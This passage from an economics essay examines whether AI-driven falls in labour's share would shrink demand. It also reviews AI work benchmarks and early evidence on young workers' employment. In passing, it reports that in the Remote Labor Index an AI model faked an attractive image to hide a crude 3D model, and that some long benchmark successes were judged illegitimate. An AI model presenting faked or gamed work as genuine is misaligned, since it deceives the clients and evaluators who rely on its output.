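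Imas turns the story into a small model. Households buy a baseline amount B regardless of income, and then spend part of whatever they earn. Workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 20 cents. If labour's share of income is s, households as a whole spend 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) of each dollar, which is 0.2 + 0.7s. Firms produce only what households buy, and there is no investment, so output is

Y = B + (0.2 + 0.7s)Y, or Y = B/(0.8 − 0.7s).

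Before AI, baseline consumption is 38 and labour's share is 0.60, so output is 38/0.38, or 100. AI then cuts prices by 30 per cent and reduces labour's share to 0.05. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, just over half its earlier level, even though the economy can produce more than ever.

The same equation shows how far labour's share can fall before output does. If baseline consumption grows by a factor g, output is below 100 whenever 38g/(0.8 − 0.7s) is less than 100. Rearranging gives

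s < (0.8 − 0.38g)/0.7.

| Baseline consumption | g | Output falls if labour's share drops below |
|---|---|---|
| Does not change | 1 | 0.60 |
| Grows by 5% | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Grows by 43% | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| Grows by 50% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Slightly more than doubles | 2.1 | 0 |

Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because labour's share would have to collapse first, and even under aggressive forecasts people keep some work for a long time. But in his own example, output can shrink without such a collapse. Baseline consumption grows by about 5 per cent, so output starts to fall once labour's share drops from 0.60 to about 0.57. Output halves in the example because the share falls all the way to 0.05.

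The example is so fragile mainly because it assumes that people buy little more when prices fall. A 30 per cent price cut that raises purchases by 5 per cent implies a price elasticity of about 0.14. If households kept spending the same amount on their baseline purchases, they would buy 43 per cent more, and labour's share could drop to 0.37 before output fell. So the example depends at least as much on people already having enough as on what happens to wages.

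Imas takes his evidence of satiation from Garicano. In 1800, lighting a home cost about a day's wage, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000, but people did not buy 40,000 times as much. A reader commenting on the essay put the increase at about 13,000 times per person. If that is correct, the elasticity is about 0.9, which means demand for light grew a little more slowly than its price fell but was nowhere near a limit. Households could also spend what they saved on light on air conditioning, foreign travel or video games, which Imas himself lists among new wants. Output would shrink in the way the model describes only if the people with money were nearly satisfied with everything at once.

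History also supports Imas's view that output is unlikely to shrink. Jones and Tonetti estimate that labour's share in American business has fallen by seven points since 1950. With no growth in baseline consumption, Imas's model would turn that into a 12 per cent fall in output. Output instead grew many times over, as people found new things to want and firms invested. Imas also expects political pressure to bring more social insurance, shorter working weeks or public wealth funds before output fell. He is probably right, but for reasons that his example does not include.

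In a second version, Imas adds investment, the most important thing missing from the example. Investment starts at 15 per cent of output, and firms own capital worth three years' output. To keep output at 100 after labour's share collapses, firms would have to invest more than 50. They invest less than that because they expect few customers, and output falls to about 37.

This version is harsher still. The result of 37 implies that cheaper goods do not raise baseline consumption, and that firms need no more capital per unit of output even though machines have replaced nearly everybody. If capital per unit of output grew in line with owners' share of income, it would rise from three years' output to about seven. Replacing worn-out machines would then take about 36 per cent of output, and output would settle near 56 instead of 37. That is still a disaster, but the extra demand for machinery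 could make up that much of the loss.

### A slump, a boom or a trap

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) uses a model in which investment can respond and the central bank has a choice of policy. Workers spend everything they earn. The richest tenth of households own all the capital and like holding wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer. In the paper's numerical example, AI gradually lowers labour's share of income from 60 to 57 per cent and raises capital's share to match. That is almost exactly the drop at which output starts to fall in Imas's example. AI would also let the economy produce 10 per cent more once firms had built the new machines.

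Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) at 5.5 per cent. Workers buy 57 per cent of output, and owners have to buy the other 43 per cent, either to consume or as new machines. Before AI, owners bought $40 of every $100 of output. With the interest rate unchanged and sales looking weak, they still buy $40 worth. That $40 is now 43 per cent of output, so output has fallen to $93. Owners are no better off, because their larger share of a smaller economy is still $40.

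If the central bank instead lowers the interest rate far enough, owners consume and invest more, and the slump becomes a boom. The table shows the long-run results of Fornaro and Wolf's equations with their parameter values, including a trap in which the central bank wants to cut rates further but cannot.

| | Before AI | Slump: rate held fixed | Boom: full employment | Trap: rate can't fall enough |
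|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 | 102 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 | 94 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 | 58 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 | 44 |
| Real return on capital | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

The boom is the most attractive version of the view that spending would move rather than disappear. Workers end up about 5 per cent better off, with a smaller share of a larger economy, but they are worse off at first. In the first year, labour's share falls to 58.5 per cent while output rises by only about 0.35 per cent, because firms haven't yet built the machines. Firms will employ everybody that year only if real wages fall by about 2.2 per cent. Employers seldom cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise by that much instead. A central bank that refused to accept this inflation would have to raise interest rates and put people out of work.

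This is surprising, because most people expect a more productive economy to have lower inflation. Frank Flight, who wrote Citadel Securities' reply to Citrini Research, also expects AI to raise inflation in the near term. But in *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, Flight (2026) attributes this to spending on AI infrastructure, together with tariffs and lower immigration. Both explanations could be true, which would make a central bank slower to help displaced workers.

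The trap comes after the first rush of investment. Owners now receive more of the economy's income and want to save much of it, so the interest rate that would keep everyone employed falls. Fornaro and Wolf assume that safe bonds pay 5 percentage points less than capital, which leaves their real return at only 0.5 per cent before AI arrives. Full employment eventually requires a real return of about −0.35 per cent, but they assume it can't go below zero, so output stays at 102 instead of 110. Nothing in the model ends this situation, so a Keynesian short run can last indefinitely.

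The result depends on a very small difference in interest rates. Output is 7 per cent lower because the central bank cannot cut the rate by another third of a percentage point, and in the table a fall of 0.8 points in the return on capital separates a deep slump from a boom. No real central bank could count on such a strong response. Fornaro and Wolf describe their numbers as highly speculative and say they are not predicting a slump.

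A floor of zero on the real interest rate is also too high for most countries. A central bank can cut its nominal rate to about zero, so with inflation at 2 per cent the real rate can fall to about −2 per cent. That would be more than enough to avoid the trap in the example. With the same parameter values, labour's share would have to fall by about ten percentage points before full employment required a rate that low. A drop of that size by 2028, which Citrini Research imagined, would be far faster than any in the American record.

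The United States currently has more room than this. The Federal Reserve's main rate was 3.75 to 4 per cent in late October, according to its *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), so it could cut by nearly 4 points. Its immediate problem is inflation, which has been above the 2 per cent target for almost six years. The bank raised rates in September for the first time in three years, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). Strong investment and high inflation fit the early stage of Fornaro and Wolf's boom, but neither would be surprising without AI, and the Federal Reserve also mentions rising energy prices. If knowledge workers lost their jobs while inflation stayed high, the bank could cut rates but might not want to.

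### When low wages reduce saving

The danger discussed so far is that owners save too much. "Robots Are Us", a paper by Kotlikoff, Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, raises the opposite concern, that automation could leave an economy with too little saving to replace its buildings and machines.

People in the model live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each. They work when young, save for retirement, and spend everything before they die. Young people can write code or provide services that machines can't, which the paper calls prayers. When technology makes code last longer, firms want more of it. Coders' pay rises and they save more, so the next generation has more capital. But old code accumulates, and eventually firms need few new programmers. Kotlikoff says the living coders are competing with dead ones. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for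 example, nobody needed to pay programmers for a better way to beat people at chess.

Programmers then go back to providing prayers, which lowers pay for that work too. Low-paid young workers save little and the old spend their savings, so the capital stock shrinks. In a simulation that Imas reports, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point. Although the economy has more code than ever, capital ends up 65 per cent lower and wages 25 per cent lower.

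Kotlikoff presents this as a shortage of demand, because later generations can't afford what the machines could make. In Imas's model and in Fornaro and Wolf's slump, by contrast, factories stand idle for lack of customers, so extra spending would help. Kotlikoff's shortage comes from having too few factories, and there would be even fewer if people spent more and saved less. Easing one problem can therefore worsen the other, since owners who save heavily can pay for new machines but may leave shops short of customers, and owners who spend freely do the opposite.

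The pessimistic result requires a low rate of saving among the young and no other source of capital. With a much higher saving rate, the same simulation leaves people permanently better off. Kotlikoff defends the assumption that each generation looks after only itself, and thinks that wealthy owners of code would move their capital abroad if a government tried to preserve it. But the richest households, who own most of the capital in Fornaro and Wolf's model, do not spend it all before they die. If AI moves income towards people like them, saving should rise. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), which uses a simpler model by three of the same economists, finds that robots are more likely to harm later generations when saving is low. For some parameter values, a small advance in robots leaves people worse off in the long run, while a large one leaves them better off.

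Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when owners' savings alone could fund automation. Suppose the little economy has to invest $26 a year to maintain its machines and keep automating. At first owners save $20 and workers save $6, so automation depends on the savings of the people it displaces. After $10 has moved from wages to profits, owners save $25. After $12 has moved, they save the whole $26, a point Edhan and Hellman call breakaway. They find that further automation can help an economy stay beyond this point even if it reduces total output, as long as enough income moves to the owners.

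Breakaway would prevent the decline in "Robots Are Us", but businesses could still lack customers. Edhan and Hellman ask whether there is enough saving to pay for the machines, and leave open whether anyone will buy what the machines make. An economy past breakaway no longer needs workers' savings, and it may need less of their labour too. Whether AI capacity raises or lowers total labour income depends on how easily it can replace workers. Near full automation, the few people who still have jobs may earn more while total labour income shrinks.

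### What the view depends on

For spending to move, people who gain from AI have to spend enough of the money or lend it to others who will. Owners' consumption probably can't do this alone, so investment matters most. AI provides much of that investment while companies are building data centres. Spending will be harder to sustain once they have built most of what they need, because profits may then be at their highest while the largest use for them is shrinking. Other firms would have to want the money for houses, power stations or products that don't exist yet, and they would want it only if they expected customers.

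Central banks can help by making borrowing cheaper, provided that AI reduces labour's share slowly and inflation is low enough for them to act. Speed matters for households too, because a family that loses its income for two years may lose its house even if total spending recovers in the third. Its mortgage lender may then lend less to everyone. Spending can also move to another country. If AI replaces Indian programmers and the savings pay for a new kitchen in California, India's economy gets little help from that spending.

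Even if all this goes well, the analysts may not get comparable jobs. If the shareholder spends the firm's savings on a restaurant meal, some of the money pays a cook and a waiter. If the shareholder buys more computing instead, most of the money goes to the owners of chips and power stations, and very little pays for labour. Total spending is the same in both cases, but it helps displaced workers only to the extent that buyers choose things people still have to make or do.

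## How much knowledge work AI can do without people

Tests of how much work AI can finish alone produce very different results. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, scores 75.5 per cent in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take a professional several hours. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, the same model passes 10.8 per cent of attempts. People who expect the money spent on knowledge workers' pay to go to AI instead can cite the APEX score, while those who expect firms to reorganise the work can cite the DAYJOB result.

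### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The average task takes an experienced professional about seven hours. An expert in the occupation compares the AI's finished work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. In *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), the best model tested won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 per cent by December 2025, according to Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025). An expert may still prefer a document that needs corrections, or reject one that a client would have accepted.

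The more recent *GDPval-AA v2.1*, from Artificial Analysis, ranks the models against each other using Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A ten-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of comparisons, so three companies' best models are practically level, and employers can choose whichever is cheapest. The ratings don't measure how often these models beat professionals, but the models presumably do so more often than GPT-5.2 did a year ago.

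The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work on a whole freelance project, which is a higher standard. According to The Decoder, its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects took more than 6,000 hours, an average of more than 25 hours each. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and has up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Human evaluators then decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

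*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) found that the best agent successfully completed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the current rate is probably higher.

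Many of the projects involve 3D models, architecture, graphic design, video or audio. In the American wage figures, the two occupational groups closest to that work earn only about 9 per cent of knowledge workers' wages. So the 15.8 per cent is a poor estimate of how much accounting or legal work AI could do.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person.

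METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

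An employer usually needs better odds than one in two. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) cites METR's estimates from early 2026, when the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only 1.5 hours at 80 per cent. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the 80 per cent horizon may still be about an eighth as long. METR fits a curve of the form

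p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50 per cent horizon. The ratio of eight makes b equal to 2/3. If the working week is a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, the curve gives these chances:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 5 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 75% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 28% |

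These numbers are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time hardly changes under different methods, but that a plausible error in the estimates of how long tasks take people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the curve is a poor guide to short tasks. Metavert also reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate.

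When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could therefore learn by trial which tasks to give the model, and get a much higher success rate than its average.

Outside software, how long a task takes a person may be a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that took freelancers longer. They can finish in minutes some digital art or coding tasks that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

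AI is also weaker at work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sequoia Capital expects AI to acquire judgement from data about good decisions, but these results suggest it hasn't yet done so.

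Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam compares an extrapolation with real work, and researchers may give AI their harder problems. But a typical company has less expertise in AI than OpenAI, so it is unlikely to get much closer to the benchmark results.

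### Why the tests disagree

Some tests give the agent exact instructions, while others leave it to find the problem. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, the Mercor test on which Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5 per cent. It found that the tasks in all three were well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

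DAYJOB gives agents messy records and incomplete instructions. In one case Surge AI describes, a client called Anna, who had moved out of her flat in August 2024, asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't warn her, as a good accountant would have, that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years.

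Scores also depend heavily on the pass mark. Sonnet 5.5 passes a DAYJOB attempt only if it earns at least 95 per cent of the marks. GDP.pdf, another Surge AI test, gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion, and has about 13 criteria for each document. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2 per cent in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If its mistakes were independent, a model that met each criterion 92 per cent of the time would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. So a score of 33 per cent can come from work that is mostly right, but somebody still has to find the mistakes.

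Some tests are hard because their designers chose difficult tasks. The best model scored 12 per cent when Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, which covers 11 fields including chip design, law and finance. But how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98 per cent on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath. The same model scores 4.8 per cent on DAYJOB's tax work.

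GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have the advantage of comparing AI with a person. DAYJOB's pass rate compares it with a list of requirements, which a busy accountant might not always meet either. Surge AI also sells training services to AI developers, so it benefits when a test exposes weaknesses. GDPval is probably the better guide for a self-contained document, but DAYJOB is more realistic for work in which the client doesn't know what to ask.

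### How people use AI at work

Usage data can show whether people hand over whole tasks or work through them with AI. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code, its coding agent, with its chat and office products. A typical session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code users left more decisions to the AI, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest from a different mix of work.

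Better models don't always lead people to delegate more. Anthropic reported in March that collaborative use had risen slightly in February 2026, three months after the release of a major new model, both in its chat product and among businesses that connect their own software to Claude. People also stay more involved in better-paid work. In tasks typical of the highest-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, but users took 1.53 times as many turns. For now, this fits the reorganisation view better than the takeover view.

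Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users on how much of their work AI could do entirely by itself. Close to six in ten expected the share to be higher in a year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People with at least 15 years of experience put the current share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, so their answers probably overstate how much of other people's work AI could do.

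Usage data can overstate or understate how much work AI does without people. A user who asks for a complete memo and then rewrites it appears to have delegated the job, as Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier study described by HR Dive. One prompt to an agent may replace a day's work but counts as a single session. According to Newsroom America, requests to OpenAI's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, but employees may have made those requests while doing the same jobs as before.

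### From a good score to a removed job

Suppose a firm gives every task to AI first, checks the result, and has a person redo the failures. The AI costs a per task, checking costs c, a person costs w, and the AI succeeds with probability p. The firm saves money if

a + c < p × w.

The average Remote Labor Index project cost $600, and Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of them. If the successes were of average value, trying Fable 5 on every project would save money only if the AI and the checking together cost less than $95 per project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each attempt, so trying it on everything could lose money even before the cost of checking. A firm that knew in advance which projects the AI could do would save at least $450 on each, minus the cost of checking.

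AI looks more cost-effective for office tasks like those in GDPval. A financial analyst on the average American salary earns about $56 an hour, so a seven-hour task costs $393. If AI attempts the task for $10 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the analyst checks the work for an hour and redoes the failures, the average cost falls to about $184. If checking takes four hours because the analyst has to trace every figure to its source, the average cost is about $353, a saving of about a tenth.

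Using AI to check the work helps less than one might hope. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. That means at least 65 per cent of the projects the AI judge accepted were not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A checker has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software.

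Mistakes that get past the checker can cost more than the work itself. If Anna missed her deadline and lost the whole tax break, she would owe $37,500 at a tax rate of 15 per cent. If one client in a hundred lost that much, the average loss would be $375 a client, which may be more than the accountant charges for the advice. Human accountants miss deadlines too, so the added cost of using AI depends on how much more often it misses them. But a professional liable for the result has reason to check AI's work carefully, even if it is usually right.

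Companies also have to give agents access to their systems. In tests, the organisers supply the files, but an agent in an accounts department needs permission to use the ledger, the email archive and perhaps the bank account. A person still has to release payments if the agent can only draft them, but an agent allowed to release them may pay a fraudulent invoice larger than the salary it saves. Even with full access, an agent may not know that a particular customer always pays late and doesn't need a reminder. METR compares the people in its tests to new hires, who lack this kind of knowledge, so an experienced employee might finish a "one-week" task much sooner.

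Reorganising takes time as well. If AI takes over 30 per cent of the hours of each of ten analysts, it frees the equivalent of three analysts' time, but all ten still have work to do. The firm has to divide the remaining work among seven people before it can do without the other three. If it would rather not dismiss anyone and one analyst leaves each year, getting down to seven takes three years. A new company that starts with seven analysts and AI agents has no such delay. Established firms may therefore lose work to newcomers before they have finished reorganising.

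### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If they did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, had a median of 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of such AI by 2050 at about 40 per cent.

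Other forecasters expect much faster progress. Naam cites influential forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do tasks that would take a person years. FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, reports that two prominent ones, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their predicted dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. Predictions that change this much within a year are weak evidence for any particular date.

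The panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too slow. In April and May, the median expert expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon is now about five hours, as in the table, and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach eight hours early in 2027. The panel's date for the larger milestone may therefore also be too late, although progress in software is weaker evidence about occupations that depend on judgement.

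Many people could lose work long before the panel's milestone. The milestone requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every occupation, but a company can replace its customer service staff once AI is good enough at customer service. Employers could also still need people after the milestone, because there could be up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation that AI can't do, including tasks that the rest depend on. The milestone also does not depend on whether the law lets AI do the work, whether customers accept it, or whether it is worth buying. AI that cost five times as much as an accountant would still qualify, but few firms would use it.

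## What jobs, pay and spending data show so far

Employers in several countries are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI does well, but nobody has yet found a large loss of jobs across a whole economy. Total US spending is still growing. So far, this evidence fits better with the view that firms will reorganise knowledge work than with the view that AI will take it over, although most of the employment data stop before autumn 2026.

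### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared how employment in each group changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

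Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the two exposed groups had kept pace, they would now employ 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022. They employ 89, a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

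The shortfall is large for the people affected but small for the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a similar sample of ADP's clients, in which workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of jobs. About 57 per cent of these workers were in the two most exposed groups, so the missing jobs come to roughly 0.9 per cent of all jobs at these firms.

Employers mostly cut hiring rather than dismissing people. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, as have other young workers. The way people use AI also seems to matter. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where users of Anthropic's Claude tend to hand over whole tasks. There was no similar fall where users tend to work through tasks with Claude, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster there. This partly matches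 Ide and Talamàs's model, in which AI that works alone harms the least knowledgeable workers. But the model also predicts that beginners will benefit most from AI that only advises, and there is little sign of that yet.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. Exposed occupations are more sensitive to remote work, for example, and employ far more graduates. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, after allowing for some of these differences. The first column covers firms that ADP has served since 2018, and the second covers those served since 2021.

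| Allowing for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 19% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18% | 17% |
| Remote work | 15% | 19% |
| Share of graduates | 9% | 6% |
| All three | 8% | 5% |

Allowing for education at least halves the gap, and in three of the four figures in the last two rows, the remainder could plausibly be chance. The pandemic may have disrupted the schooling of today's young graduates, or employers may simply want fewer of them. But AI is good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the figures with and without this adjustment as a range. Young people also lost ground in exposed occupations with few graduates, so education can't be the whole explanation.

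Earlier trends also make it hard to isolate AI's effect on jobs. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home but waiters couldn't. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and had already happened when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. AI could explain the other 17, but whatever was reducing employment in these occupations before ChatGPT may also have continued.

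If the Census Bureau's household survey is right, my main worry is that ADP's clients may not resemble other employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, by the same economists, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Until someone resolves it, the 19 per cent figure is better applied to ADP's clients than to the whole country.

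### Employers that adopted AI early

Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, but not which employers use it. Denmark has unusually good records of AI use and employment. Its statistics office has asked firms about AI every year since 2022, and a separate register records every wage payment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no use.

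Adopters were larger than non-adopters and had more staff in exposed occupations, so comparing headcounts directly would be misleading. Instead, the economists estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far it later departed from that trend. Relative to non-adopters, adopters were about 6 per cent below their expected employment after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. Many of them may have grown more slowly than before rather than shrunk.

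The whole gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose employment was about 15 per cent below its expected path. Larger adopters kept to their expected path but moved jobs from exposed occupations to others. Adopters adjusted by hiring less, as ADP's clients did. Across all adopters, employment was about 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in the rest, and wages did not change.

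The weak point is the expected path, which projects almost three years of growth from only two. Those two years, 2021 and 2022, were unusual because firms were recovering from the pandemic. If adopters had been hiring unusually fast, their growth would later have slowed even without AI. Overestimating their trend by a little under 4 percentage points a year, relative to non-adopters, would produce the entire 11 per cent gap and make it widen steadily, as it does. The much larger drop in exposed occupations makes AI a more likely cause, unless firms had been filling those jobs fastest during the recovery.

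Bonin and colleagues don't claim a causal effect either, because a firm that adopts AI may already have planned to employ fewer people. About half the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, which would be surprising if it had let them do without a tenth of their staff. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also describes a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found the same weakness among young Danish workers, but found no connection with whether their employers encouraged the use of AI.

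The Danish study suggests that research based on exposure alone can overstate how much firms' AI adoption reduces jobs. Exposed industries in Denmark have lost jobs relative to others, but AI adoption by firms accounts for only about a quarter of the difference. Most of it arises because those industries contain more firms that are shrinking anyway. AI could still be causing some of that shrinkage. For example, a translation agency that doesn't use AI may lose work because its clients use it.

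In France, falling recruitment has hardly changed the number of people employed. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, compared permanent hires across more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). But the number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *IA générative*.

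Suppose an employer has 100 young employees, and each year 20 leave and are replaced. If departures fall by 23 per cent and hires by 28 per cent, about 15.4 people leave and 14.4 join. The employer hires almost six fewer people a year, but the group shrinks by only one. So the 75,000 permanent hires that France loses each year in this way are not 75,000 lost jobs. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

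We can't tell from this which change came first. Employees may stay in their jobs because they see fewer openings elsewhere, or employers may advertise fewer jobs because fewer people leave. Either way, new graduates find it harder to get hired. The French figures cover only permanent contracts, so they may miss young people who took temporary jobs.

Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall drop in Swedish job adverts mainly to a weak economy rather than to AI. But in fields where AI is useful, employment is falling among young people and rising among older workers, much as in the American data.

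### Unemployment among recent graduates

If young people are missing out on jobs exposed to AI, we might expect more of them to be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying.

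Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates in June to August 2026 compared with the same months of the previous four years. They compared summers because that is when graduates enter the job market, and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or people their own age without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one. Including them adds almost two points to graduate unemployment but still shows no increase in 2026.

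This result conflicts less with the ADP study than it seems to. Young people at ADP's clients lost jobs in exposed occupations but gained them in others, so their total employment was only about 2 per cent lower. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. Some of the damage may therefore be to the quality of graduates' first jobs, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

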